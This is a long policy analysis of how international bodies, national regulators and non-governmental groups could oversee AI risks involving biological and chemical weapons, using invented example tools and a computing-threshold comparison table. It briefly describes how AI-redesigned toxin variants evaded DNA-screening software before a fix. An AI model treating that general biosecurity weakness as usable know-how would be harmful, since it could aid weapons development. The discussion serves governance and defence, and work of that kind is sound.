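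The science and technology mechanism that BWC members are negotiating would help with thresholds, but its yearly reporting is much too slow for a company about to release a model. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes a two-day rehearsal for such a mechanism in Trieste in February 2024, where experts from all five UN regional groups discussed what AI might mean for biosecurity and the treaty. This is decent evidence that a politically balanced group can be assembled to discuss AI, but not that it could give a confidential opinion on a particular model within a few days.

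The missing counterpart could be quite small. Perhaps ten specialists, on call and cleared to handle secrets, could do the work that the seconded chemists do in the invented case. A few rich governments could pay for them, but the BWC's members would still have to agree to let them give an opinion in the treaty's name, and funding can't secure that agreement.

### What could fill the gap meanwhile

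The AI agency could appoint its own biological panel, perhaps from the roster of experts whom governments nominate for the UN Secretary-General's investigations of alleged attacks. These experts would know the subject and come from many countries. But Russia and its partners have already asked for a review of the investigation mechanism, and using its roster to judge American AI models, which is not its purpose, could give them another reason to object.

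The World Health Organization is another possible recipient of warnings about weapons. It has specialists in dangerous diseases and a system for receiving urgent reports, but no role in policing weapons. It also relies on governments to report outbreaks candidly, and some might become less candid if it received weapons warnings too.

The group that NTI and Concordia AI set up could make results easier to compare. It brings together testers from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to agree on shared terms and a minimum standard for reporting. This matters for referrals because two laboratories can get different results from the same model by testing it differently. Its conventions will be voluntary, though, and its rules limit it to public information and general discussion that avoids operational detail, according to NTI (2026). The group could therefore improve the form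 an agency uses to report an alarming result without being able to examine the result itself.

Government testing bodies could exchange more sensitive findings through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in 2024. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* recommends tiers of membership, with established institutes at the core, and agreement on which kinds of information to share. Core members could warn each other quickly about a test result that raised biological concerns. But China was not among the network's ten founding members, so a warning might not reach one of the two countries that build most of the leading models.

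States could also let the AI agency make provisional biological judgements under a clause in its founding treaty. It would be safer to keep this power in force and require the agency's members to vote every few years on whether to keep it, with a report from BWC members on their progress in setting up their own body. If the clause instead expired after, say, five years, the agency would lose the power even if the BWC still had no body to take over.

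## The case for national authorities or a separate biological agency

The divided mandate fails in biology because no treaty body can act on the AI agency's findings. This is one reason to consider two alternatives. National governments could do the work themselves, since they already have legal power over companies, or states could jointly create the biological institution that the BWC has never had.

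### What governments can do that an agency cannot

In the invented chemical case, the AI agency and the OPCW could only advise, and Country A's regulator made every binding decision. Most designs for an international body also rely on national regulators for binding decisions, so it is fair to ask how much the body itself would add.

Governments also control much more than AI models. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures that the research organisation RAND recommends against AI-assisted biological attacks. They include restricting sensitive information, making materials harder to get, detecting misuse early and preparing the health system well enough to deter attackers. A government can inspect laboratories, arrest suspects, stock vaccines and order DNA suppliers to check their customers, but an AI agency could do none of this, even with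 a direct mandate.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes a US strategy based on similar thinking. It starts from the worry that older ways of deterring an attack work less well when many more people could carry one out. A resilient country would notice an attack, trace it and recover, which gives an attacker less to gain. The recommendations on prevention cover general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools, DNA suppliers and laboratories. Others cover outbreak monitoring, finding out who was responsible, emergency response and supply chains. International cooperation is a small part of the plan, within the chapter on resilience.

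American law is far from this. The Belfer Center calls the present system fragmented and slow, with mostly voluntary safeguards on advanced models and DNA screening rules that don't bind the whole private market. In October 2026 President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, objects that the accord leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He adds that a Senate bill to expand DNA screening has not advanced since January.

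Panjabi wants governments to agree in advance which events should trigger which actions. In 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, he advised against alerting the president, because his team had already settled on sustained spread between people as the trigger. For AI he suggests three warning signs:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement. He pairs this with independent testing of models before release.
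- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to trace designs back to the software that produced them.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Screening of DNA suppliers and automated laboratories should then expand.

This list is sensible, but independent testing has to start before the first sign appears, because testing is one of the main ways to find it. The government would need to have testers with legal access to models by then.

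### Washington's rejection of global governance

The US government opposes any role for international bodies in regulating AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, it rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", which the Stimson Center noted was a change from the earlier US tone. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, repeated the position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

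Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argues that AI governance has to be local because countries have different needs. He says central bureaucracies slow down adoption, and the powers they gather in the name of safety could be used for "tyrannical control". In his view, rules that focus on speculative risks protect established companies and shut poorer countries out of the AI economy. He also cites nuclear power as a technology that fear left underused for decades, though supporters of an "IAEA for AI" draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history.

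These reasons are fairly good where countries want different things, as with speech or schooling, but weaker for biological weapons, which nearly every government has agreed to ban and which can spread disease across borders. Kratsios himself prefers rules for particular sectors and uses of AI, and a narrow rule on weapons would seem to qualify.

His objection probably has more to do with power than with the subject. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the American position to doubts about large-scale AI risks and a desire to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The United States could counter that influence by leading those bodies, but it is trying to shrink their role.

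The position is more flexible in practice. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but also described talks about working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. His examples did not include biological weapons, and the administration had not decided what to do. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that the White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. A government willing to exchange incident reports with Beijing might also share a warning about a biological test result, even if it would never admit an agency's inspectors.

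### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has given the European Commission much stronger powers over AI companies. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model, using its own staff or independent experts. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

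The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies must test these models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law's preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers among the risks to consider, including the risk that a model could make weapons easier to develop.

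A code of practice from July 2025 turns this into more specific commitments. Companies that sign agree to assess every such model for four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply with the law and show the Commission how they do so. The European system therefore covers chemical weapons explicitly, which most proposals for an AI agency do not.

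The EU's AI Act has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a state weapons programme. It also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission has no role in judging whether a country has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention.

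The European Commission is the closest thing to an international AI regulator, since its decisions apply in 27 countries. But it depends on a common market, shared courts and decades of law that no global body has. A global agency with the same formal powers would find it much harder to make a company obey.

### Amodei's outline for American legislation

Anthropic's chief executive published an outline on 30 November 2026 that would bring American law closer to the European model and in some respects take it further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises its five parts:

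1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training an advanced model or start using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test advanced models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
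4. A waiting period would limit the use of a much stronger model to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

As in his earlier proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, including one that a company used only internally. This matters for weapons because an employee or a thief could misuse such a model. The outline again doesn't name chemical weapons, though they could come under "other key national security risks".

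Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. California and New York already require developers of advanced models to test them and publish a summary of the results, as Amodei noted in his company's earlier policy framework. Liability is weak protection against a pandemic because a court can award damages only afterwards and no company could pay for millions of deaths.

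It is uncertain whether Congress will pass anything like this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

How much a law achieves depends on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a different American proposal, under which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each advanced model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the company could release it if CAISI missed a deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would have almost no effect. The institute also points out that only about five companies build the most advanced models, so a government team could plausibly test them all. This is an advantage for national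 regulation, at least while the number stays small.

### Models from countries without a regulator

Suppose a company in a country with no AI law trains a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon, and posts the weights online. The European Commission could fine the company and order it to withdraw the model, but the company might have no staff or money in Europe. American police could arrest someone in the United States who used the model to prepare an attack, but neither they nor the Commission could delete the copies of the weights.

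National regulators cannot delete copies of a model after its release, and neither could an international agency. An agency might have helped before the release, depending on why the developer's country has no regulator. A government that lacks money and specialists might gladly let an agency test models on its behalf, and national regulation offers it no comparable help. A government that uses lax rules to attract developers would probably refuse to join. Trade pressure and limits on the chips it can buy would be the most promising tools against it, and the United States and the EU can apply both without a new institution.

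Amodei's plan relies partly on such limits. He would block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, prevent Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres and protect American models from theft. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that these measures are enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would have to reach an agreement.

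Lifland is mainly worried about humans losing control of superhuman AI. The timing problem is worse for biological weapons in one respect, because a model can help an attacker without being the world's best. Chinese companies already give away many of the strongest downloadable models. An American law that delayed a domestic model by three months would do little to stop an attacker from getting the same help from a free foreign model.

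National authorities can better address the risk from foreign models through controls outside AI. An attacker with a foreign model still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work, and Panjabi argues that AI has not yet removed those barriers. A government that makes every DNA supplier on its territory screen orders gets some protection against the misuse of any model. But screening rules, like AI rules, apply only within the country's borders. An attacker abroad can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and a contagious disease could then reach the countries that regulated carefully. National regulation is therefore strongest against attackers at home who use a company's online service. Protection against other attackers requires some international arrangement, even if countries only promise to warn each other and to screen DNA orders to the same standard.

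### The organisation the United States refused in 2001

Negotiators had designed a biological agency in detail by 2001. In March of that year, Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the BWC verification talks, circulated a complete draft protocol. It would have created an Organisation for the Prohibition of Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons, with the same three main organs as the OPCW.

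Members would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. The secretariat would have studied the declarations and sent staff to randomly chosen declared sites. These visits were meant to keep declarations accurate, since no government would know which of its sites would be visited next. If a declaration looked wrong, the organisation could have asked for an explanation. Members could also have requested an investigation of a suspected attack or a suspicious site.

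The United States rejected the draft that July. It doubted that the protocol would catch violators and worried about company secrets. It also feared that the visits would expose its biodefence work and that the protocol would weaken export controls. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference then under way adjourned for a year. Several other governments also objected to the draft, so it might have failed anyway.

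If the organisation that states declined to create in 2001 existed today, it would have no obvious power over AI developers, because its declarations and visits would concern places where people handle organisms. But an AI agency could send a worrying test result to the organisation's secretariat, which would have specialists and confidentiality rules. The organisation would largely fill the missing half of the divided mandate.

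### Kazakhstan's proposed agency

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan revived the idea in September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. He proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety that would be based on the BWC and answer to the UN Security Council. The Council's role worried other governments, because its permanent members could have protected themselves and their allies. It was also unclear how the agency would fit alongside the World Health Organization.

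Kazakhstan has since changed the plan substantially. It replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name. Its *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024) leaves decisions about the agency to the BWC's members. The agency would take over the members' annual reports from the Implementation Support Unit, along with the staff and money for them. It would also run programmes for peaceful biology, host the treaty's scientific advisers and arrange emergency help for a country under attack without waiting for the Security Council.

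Verification would come later, with members first agreeing in principle that the agency should do it and then negotiating the method. Kazakhstan cites the IAEA as a precedent, since it already existed when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the job of inspecting the treaty's members. This order would keep the hardest dispute from holding up everything else, but it could also leave the world with a well-run agency that never receives any power to inspect.

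In November 2024 a UN General Assembly committee adopted a Kazakh-led resolution without a vote. The resolution only encourages BWC members to consider "the possibility" of an agency, so The Trench's *Biological weapons* seems too generous in concluding that all states accepted the need for an international organisation. The EU said it was too early to endorse a single solution. The United States, then under President Biden, described a self-governing organisation with a mandate distinct from those of the health bodies. This was more favourable than the US position in 2001, but it did not commit the country to Kazakhstan's plan.

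The agency remains a proposal. BWC members have chosen to negotiate separate mechanisms for science advice and cooperation, so creating an agency would later require merging them. The Trench forecasts that the process will run past the 2027 Review Conference and most likely past the one after that. It also warns that Kazakhstan's draft statute, with 24 articles, may be too detailed for members who haven't yet agreed on what an agency should do. Kazakhstan is still campaigning for the agency, and the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and Russia Hold Interagency Consultations on Biological Security* (2026) records that officials meeting in Moscow on 29 May discussed promoting it. Russian support could help in a body that works by consensus, but it may make some Western governments more suspicious.

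The agency is only partly an alternative to deferral. It would be a new institution, but it would belong to the BWC's members and depend on the same consensus among them.

### A biosecurity body without governments

A group of specialists has avoided that problem by not asking governments for a treaty. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is an independent non-profit in Geneva that grew out of work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and began operating in 2024. Its first priority has been screening DNA orders. It offers suppliers free software that checks orders for dangerous DNA, and it works on common screening standards.

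IBBIS has also dealt with AI. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. The team had warned the software's makers before publishing and helped them improve it. It did not publish the most sensitive data, and IBBIS agreed to decide which scientists could see it. A treaty body might have spent years negotiating who should decide.

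IBBIS can act quickly because it has so little power. It cannot require suppliers to screen orders, and it has no right to examine a company's unreleased model or receive a government's secrets. It also depends on donors. It could write standards for a future agency or a group of national regulators, but a body with legal authority would have to enforce them on companies.

### AI skills in a biological agency

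None of these bodies was designed mainly to examine AI models. Kazakhstan's paper mentions AI once, in a list of scientific developments that includes gene editing, and leaves staff skills for later discussion. A new biological agency would probably start with a staff of microbiologists, lawyers and former inspectors.

That would be a serious weakness if it tried to test models itself. Good testers get the best performance out of a model by giving it suitable software tools and trying many approaches. A biologist who only typed questions into a chatbot might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. Testing is also moving beyond questions and answers. Pannu (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives about a test in which leading models beat most human experts at tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment. Judging such a result also takes experience of laboratories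 like these.

A separate biological agency could hire a small AI team or borrow one from the national AI institutes that already test models. Getting access to unreleased models would be harder, since developers would have no duty to provide it unless governments imposed one. It would therefore make more sense for the agency's specialists to judge test results than for the agency to run the tests. The agency would not cover chemical weapons, which would stay with the OPCW.

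A few willing governments could start such an agency outside the BWC and have it working much sooner. The agency would see many of the most capable models before release only if the United States or China took part, and its opinions would not carry the authority of the treaty's members.

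## How each institution would treat biodesign tools

An AI agency, the OPCW and the BWC's members would each notice different software. Suppose that three tools exist, all of them invented:

- Six researchers at a university train a model that designs proteins and post it online for anyone to download. The training took 10^22 arithmetic operations.
- A company sells a service that plans how to make a given chemical. Most of its customers are drug companies, but anyone with an email address can open a trial account.
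- A large AI company runs a general-purpose assistant, which it trained with more than 10^26 operations. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the assistant chooses and runs the protein model or the synthesis planner, or both.

Suppose also that states have created an AI agency that tests models and advises national regulators, like the one in the invented chemical referral. Its founding treaty requires it to test every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which EU law presumes systemic risk. The agency would have to test the assistant. The protein model used only a thousandth of the threshold amount, and the synthesis planner probably used even less.

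### What a computing threshold misses

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a developer can work out how much computing a model will use before training starts, and nobody has to argue about whether the finished model is dangerous. The amount of computing is also a fair guide to the ability of general-purpose models, but it is a poor guide for biodesign tools.

| | Arithmetic operations in training | Compared with the largest biological models |
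|---|---|---|
| California's law on advanced models | 10^26 | 100 times as many |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 10 times as many |
| Largest biology-specific models | About 10^24 | |
| Former US reporting rule for biological models | 10^23 | A tenth |
| The invented protein model | 10^22 | A hundredth |
| Smallest biological models with a published figure | 10^17 | A ten-millionth |

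The figures for real biological models come from Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which describes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Both thresholds now in force are higher than every figure Epoch AI has for a biology-specific model. But it has figures for only a small share of the models, and drug companies may have trained larger ones without publishing anything about them.

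Growth in computing might close part of the gap. In a separate analysis of 35 leading models, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train the top protein language models, which learn from biological sequences much as chatbots learn from text, was growing about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 10^24 to 10^25 operations in about 21 months. More specialised models use roughly a tenth as much computing, and theirs was growing about 2.2-fold a year, so they would take almost six years to reach 10^25. Both growth rates are very uncertain.

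The United States tried a lower threshold. An executive order of October 2023 applied to developers who used more than 10^23 operations to train models mainly on biological sequences. They had to tell the government about their cybersecurity, testing and other precautions, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. Peppin (2025) notes that the order set a higher threshold for other models. At least two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, have since passed 10^23 operations. But the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, and no American rule has replaced the biological threshold.

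Even under that rule, the invented protein model would have fallen short of the threshold by a factor of ten. The rule would not have covered the synthesis planner at all, because the planner was trained on chemical reactions rather than biological sequences. An agency could keep lowering the threshold, but Epoch AI thinks that the supply of good data limits biological models more than computing does, and that computing may matter even less for misuse. About a fifth of the models in its database adapt existing ones, and 58 of them build on a single family, ESM-2. Adapting a model usually takes far less computing than training one from scratch, so a developer could add a worrying ability without coming near any threshold.

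The European Commission's guidance also normally treats a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that outputs protein sequences would therefore usually fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however large it was.

### Choosing tools by what they can do

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed tools by what they could do rather than by their size. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes their method. The team defined eight categories, from vaccine design to software that plans experiments, and found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the scientific literature and the rest through experts and targeted searches. It narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier, then to 57 that covered a wide range of tasks and designs. It scored the 57 on abilities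 that could help with misuse, and on how mature and how easy to obtain each tool was.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", the level of highest concern. It rated another 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and found that the other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60 per cent of the Red tools were open source.

The team chose the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all biological software is dangerous. The team built the index to decide which tools deserve proper testing, and a high score doesn't prove that a tool could help someone cause harm. The team recommends urgent testing for the priority tools.

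An AI agency with a modest staff could review roughly 1,100 tools and then test 13. But the list would go out of date quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. The agency would also have to deal with many governments, since developers in 24 countries made the 57 tools and developers in 76 countries made the full set. RAND is building an observatory that will track new tools continuously, with a public summary and fuller assessments for "trusted government audiences". An international agency would find it harder than RAND to decide which governments to trust with the fuller assessments.

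An agency also needs to know what to test for. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) draws on biologists' experience with risky research. American policy lists kinds of experiment that call for a risk assessment because they could make a pathogen more dangerous. For each kind, the paper gives an example of an AI capability that could do similar work by computer. When the paper was written, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of these capabilities, designing virus variants that escape immunity.

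They recommend testing for capabilities rather than checking whether a model knows about particular pathogens. A list of pathogens provides a clear rule, but it misses new threats and can create false confidence. They still consider such lists useful for controlling physical samples and exports. Testers should begin with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, finish before the model is released, and decide in advance which results would lead to which restrictions.

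If the AI agency adopted this order of priorities, it would address toxins, which the OPCW covers, last. Pannu and colleagues rank toxins below contagious diseases, while the CWC bans a toxin weapon even if it could hurt only a few people.

Testing a biological model also takes different methods from testing a chatbot, because testers cannot question it in English. The developers of Evo 2 tested their model by adapting an existing performance benchmark. A benchmark can only suggest that a design would work. Confirming it requires making the design in a laboratory, which could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for tests that use harmless stand-ins. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no independent tester had published a biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

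### Whether software can be a prohibited item

Neither treaty is likely to prohibit a tool built for drug discovery. A computer program is not an agent or a toxin. It might count as equipment under Article I of the BWC, but only if it was designed for using an agent as a weapon, as with software that controls a device for spreading disease. A program that designs proteins does not fit that description. The CWC is narrower still, and counts equipment as a chemical weapon only if it is specifically designed for use directly with chemical munitions and devices.

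The best argument for reading the treaties broadly concerns synthetic DNA. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the BWC covers synthetic DNA although the drafters never mentioned it. The paper relies on the treaty's wording, the declarations of review conferences, and a general principle that international law covers new technologies unless states exclude them. The International Court of Justice applied that principle to nuclear weapons.

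This reasoning applies less well to software. DNA can become part of a biological agent, while a design program is part of the method used to make one. Banning a weapon regardless of how it is made is different from banning the method. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) likewise apply the ban to an AI-designed pathogen and its purpose, not to the technology behind it.

Members could well disagree anyway about whether the BWC covers a computer file, as they have about insects. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands maintained that the convention does not cover insects.

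Supplying lawful software can break a treaty. The CWC forbids its members to help anyone, in any way, to do what it prohibits, so a government that gave the synthesis planner to a group it knew was making a nerve agent would violate it. Article III of the BWC forbids members to help states or international organisations make biological weapons, but that clause does not mention individuals. To stop a terrorist from getting such help, a government would act under its Article IV duty to prevent weapons-making on its territory, or under Security Council Resolution 1540.

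In most cases, then, the software would be evidence of purpose. The assistant's records might show that a customer who claimed to be developing a vaccine had asked only about making an agent more harmful. Bijl and colleagues propose judging laboratories by such signs because nobody can observe intent directly. They would rate each site on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency, then sort the sites into four tiers. A site in the worst tier could face an international investigation.

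An obvious weakness of their method is that a laboratory may lack safety paperwork because it is poor. They recognise this and want to help such laboratories meet the standard. The BWC also has no auditors to do the rating.

A government can require a licence for software that no treaty prohibits. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that states' export controls cover a growing volume of biological transfers, particularly of software and technical information. But Alexanian and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found export control lists for biological materials in only 40 per cent of UN member states. The lists of the Australia Group, the best-known shared set, are voluntary, as INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* notes. Most export rules also exempt software that anyone can already download. The university group could therefore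 need a licence to send its protein model to one foreign colleague but not to publish it online for anyone to download.

### The protein model

With a 10^25 threshold, the AI agency would have no reason to contact the university. If its mandate named biodesign tools, or let the agency choose them with an index like RAND's, the agency could ask to test the protein model before release. It could then recommend that the researchers leave certain viral data out of training, or keep the model on their own server and let other scientists use it through a website.

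Few developers take such steps unprompted. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2 per cent of the models in its database, and more than half of those were leading general-purpose models. Only 2.5 per cent had a documented risk assessment. Evo 2 and the downloadable version of ESM3 are exceptions, because their developers filtered some pathogens out of the training data. Epoch AI warns that once a model is public, further training can undo the effect of such filtering.

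The numbers are low partly because universities produce most of the published models, and academic custom favours sharing everything freely. According to Pannu and colleagues, more than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have signed a voluntary commitment to test models for serious dangers before release, but the commitment doesn't define those dangers. A research group of six has no compliance department, so an agency that wanted its cooperation should probably offer to run the test itself.

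Once the researchers have posted the model, the agency can only warn people about it. GovAI recommends that scientists show a biosafety certificate before getting access to models with high-risk biological abilities. This could work well for a model on a university's server, but nobody checks certificates on a public download page.

The OPCW would be interested in the protein model only because some toxins are proteins. Its staff could explain the CWC to the researchers, or ask the country's National Authority to do so. The OPCW couldn't demand a test, and its inspectors would have nothing to inspect at a computer science department that holds no chemicals.

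Under the BWC, the duty would fall on the researchers' own government. Review conferences have agreed that Article IV calls for laws and penalties to stop anyone from doing what the BWC bans. A government could reasonably conclude either that it must regulate the riskiest biodesign tools or that laboratory rules are enough, and no one at the BWC could overrule it. Other members might complain that restricting the tools violated Article X, which protects the peaceful exchange of biological information, and the Implementation Support Unit could circulate their letters.

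### The synthesis planner

The OPCW has thought hardest about software of this kind. Four of the 16 recommendations that the OPCW's scientific advisers made in March 2026 bear on it directly:

- The Secretariat should keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and pay special attention to tools that the public can use without any verification. It should try to make these companies aware of the risks and encourage them to govern their products actively.
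- The OPCW should form partnerships with AI developers, chemists, and the publishers and journals that print their research, so that developers learn about the CWC and about how AI could undermine it.
- The OPCW should draw up a list of signs of AI misuse for national authorities, perhaps through workshops with members' experts.
- The OPCW should formally monitor automated laboratories and build up its own ability to judge them, through regular technical assessments, contact with leading developers and exercises based on realistic uses. It should study how remote access and a reduced need for human skill are changing the field.

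The invented planner would be near the top of the vendor list because a trial account requires only an email address. The OPCW could write to the company and suggest that it verify its customers' identities. The company might agree, or it might decide that these checks would drive away too many trial customers. If it refused, the OPCW could do nothing more itself, but the company's government could. Article VI of the CWC requires each member to ensure that people on its territory develop toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and the government could cite that duty in a law on customer checks.

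The advisers suggest four possible signs of misuse: acquiring or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, making unusual queries on a synthesis platform, using anonymous software connections for sensitive questions, and rapidly trying out new precursors. They add that misuse can be accidental, for instance when a user lacks the expertise to understand what a tool is proposing.

These signs would be useful to police who already had a suspect, but harder to use for finding one, because only the company that runs the platform can see unusual queries. A national authority would learn of them only if the company kept records, reviewed them and reported what it found. A downloaded planner would leave no records with anyone except its user. There would also be many false alarms, because chemists who develop cancer drugs often ask about highly toxic compounds, and a drug company may prefer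 an anonymous connection to protect its trade secrets.

The advisers had also discussed a more active role. According to a summary of their third meeting, which the OPCW (2025) published in December, one subgroup considered working with developers of generative AI to watch for misuse, alongside the new AI safety institutes. The final recommendation on partnerships mainly covers dialogue and awareness. That is probably realistic, since the OPCW has no authority over software companies, but it could have asked developers to report serious cases voluntarily.

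A customer could send a synthesis plan straight to an automated laboratory. If the laboratory does not ask what the order is for, it could make the chemical without any chemist having looked at the plan. GovAI proposes physical containment standards for laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments, including conditions under which work must stop until a person has reviewed it. The proposal is meant for biology, but the OPCW could apply the same idea to chemistry.

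The AI agency would probably overlook the planner. It is too small to meet a computing threshold, and even an agency that used RAND's categories might miss it, because the RAND index is about biology. The BWC covers toxins but no other chemicals, so its members would have little reason to discuss the planner unless someone used it to make a toxin.

### The assistant

The assistant is the only tool the AI agency would certainly test, in much the same way as it would test the model in the invented chemical referral.

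Testing the assistant by itself would miss much of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry group of leading AI developers, describes agents that can plan, remember earlier steps, use outside software and carry out long tasks on their own. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that coding agents can already operate biological design software from a researcher's general instructions. Zakaria likewise argues that a biodesign tool only specialists can operate seems fairly safe, but becomes less safe once a general-purpose model can operate it for other people.

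The agency would therefore have to test the assistant together with the tools it can run, and repeat the test when important new ones appear. If it approved the assistant in March and the university posted the protein model in June, the assistant would then be able to do things nobody had tested, although its developer had changed nothing. A computing threshold triggers one test per model, so the agency would need a second trigger, such as the release of a new tool with a Red rating. Pannu and colleagues observed in 2025 that no study had yet measured how combining such tools changes the risk.

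The assistant's developer can also control how it uses tools that no regulator oversees. The company can stop the assistant from running the protein model, or allow this only for customers whose work it has checked. NTI reports that some companies already limit public access to agents that use biological tools. Biologists with harmless projects told NTI's interviewers that the safeguards often block them too. The Frontier Model Forum suggests one way to reduce this problem. Its brief focuses on tools that contribute materially to biological design and engineering, and largely leaves aside those that only classify or interpret data.

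Such controls do not affect a user who runs a downloadable general-purpose model with the same tools. The agency could still test that model before its release if it were large enough to cross the threshold.

The OPCW could invite the assistant's developer into its partnerships, and might add the assistant to the vendor list, although synthesis planning is only one of its many uses. It could also ask the developer how the assistant responds to questions about chemicals on the CWC's schedules. Under the BWC, the developer's government would again have to decide what Article IV requires. BWC members could ask that government about the assistant at their annual meeting, but they would have no right to see the test results.

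### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers that screen their orders offer some protection no matter which tool a customer used, even if no institution has examined it. So it matters whether screening still works against designs made with AI.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this with four DNA companies in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), the Microsoft-led study for which IBBIS controls access to the most sensitive data. Screening software usually looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. The researchers used open-source protein design tools to produce, on a computer, thousands of versions of a toxin with different sequences but a similar predicted structure. Most of these versions might have passed the screening, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The fix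 took ten months and went to DNA companies worldwide.

After the fix, the software caught 97 per cent of the sequences that the team considered most dangerous, according to Donlon, who writes for the engineering site GlobalSpec. The study is good evidence that screening had a weakness and that a small group could repair most of it within a year. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the weakness was, because all the sequences were computer predictions and the researchers could not say how many would have worked as toxins.

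AI has advanced since the study appeared. *ADAPT* (2026), a proposal for a research programme on detecting AI-designed threats, gives an example of how quickly expert opinion can become outdated. In April 2025, the US National Academies judged that AI tools could not design a complete virus. By September, researchers had published working AI-designed genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Existing screening could still recognise those genomes because they closely resembled natural ones.

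*Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that suppliers should screen for what a sequence would do instead of what it looks like, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Such screening is still largely a research project. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) offers free screening software and predicts that screening will keep dangerous pathogens out of most people's reach for many years, but says that better protein design will gradually weaken it.

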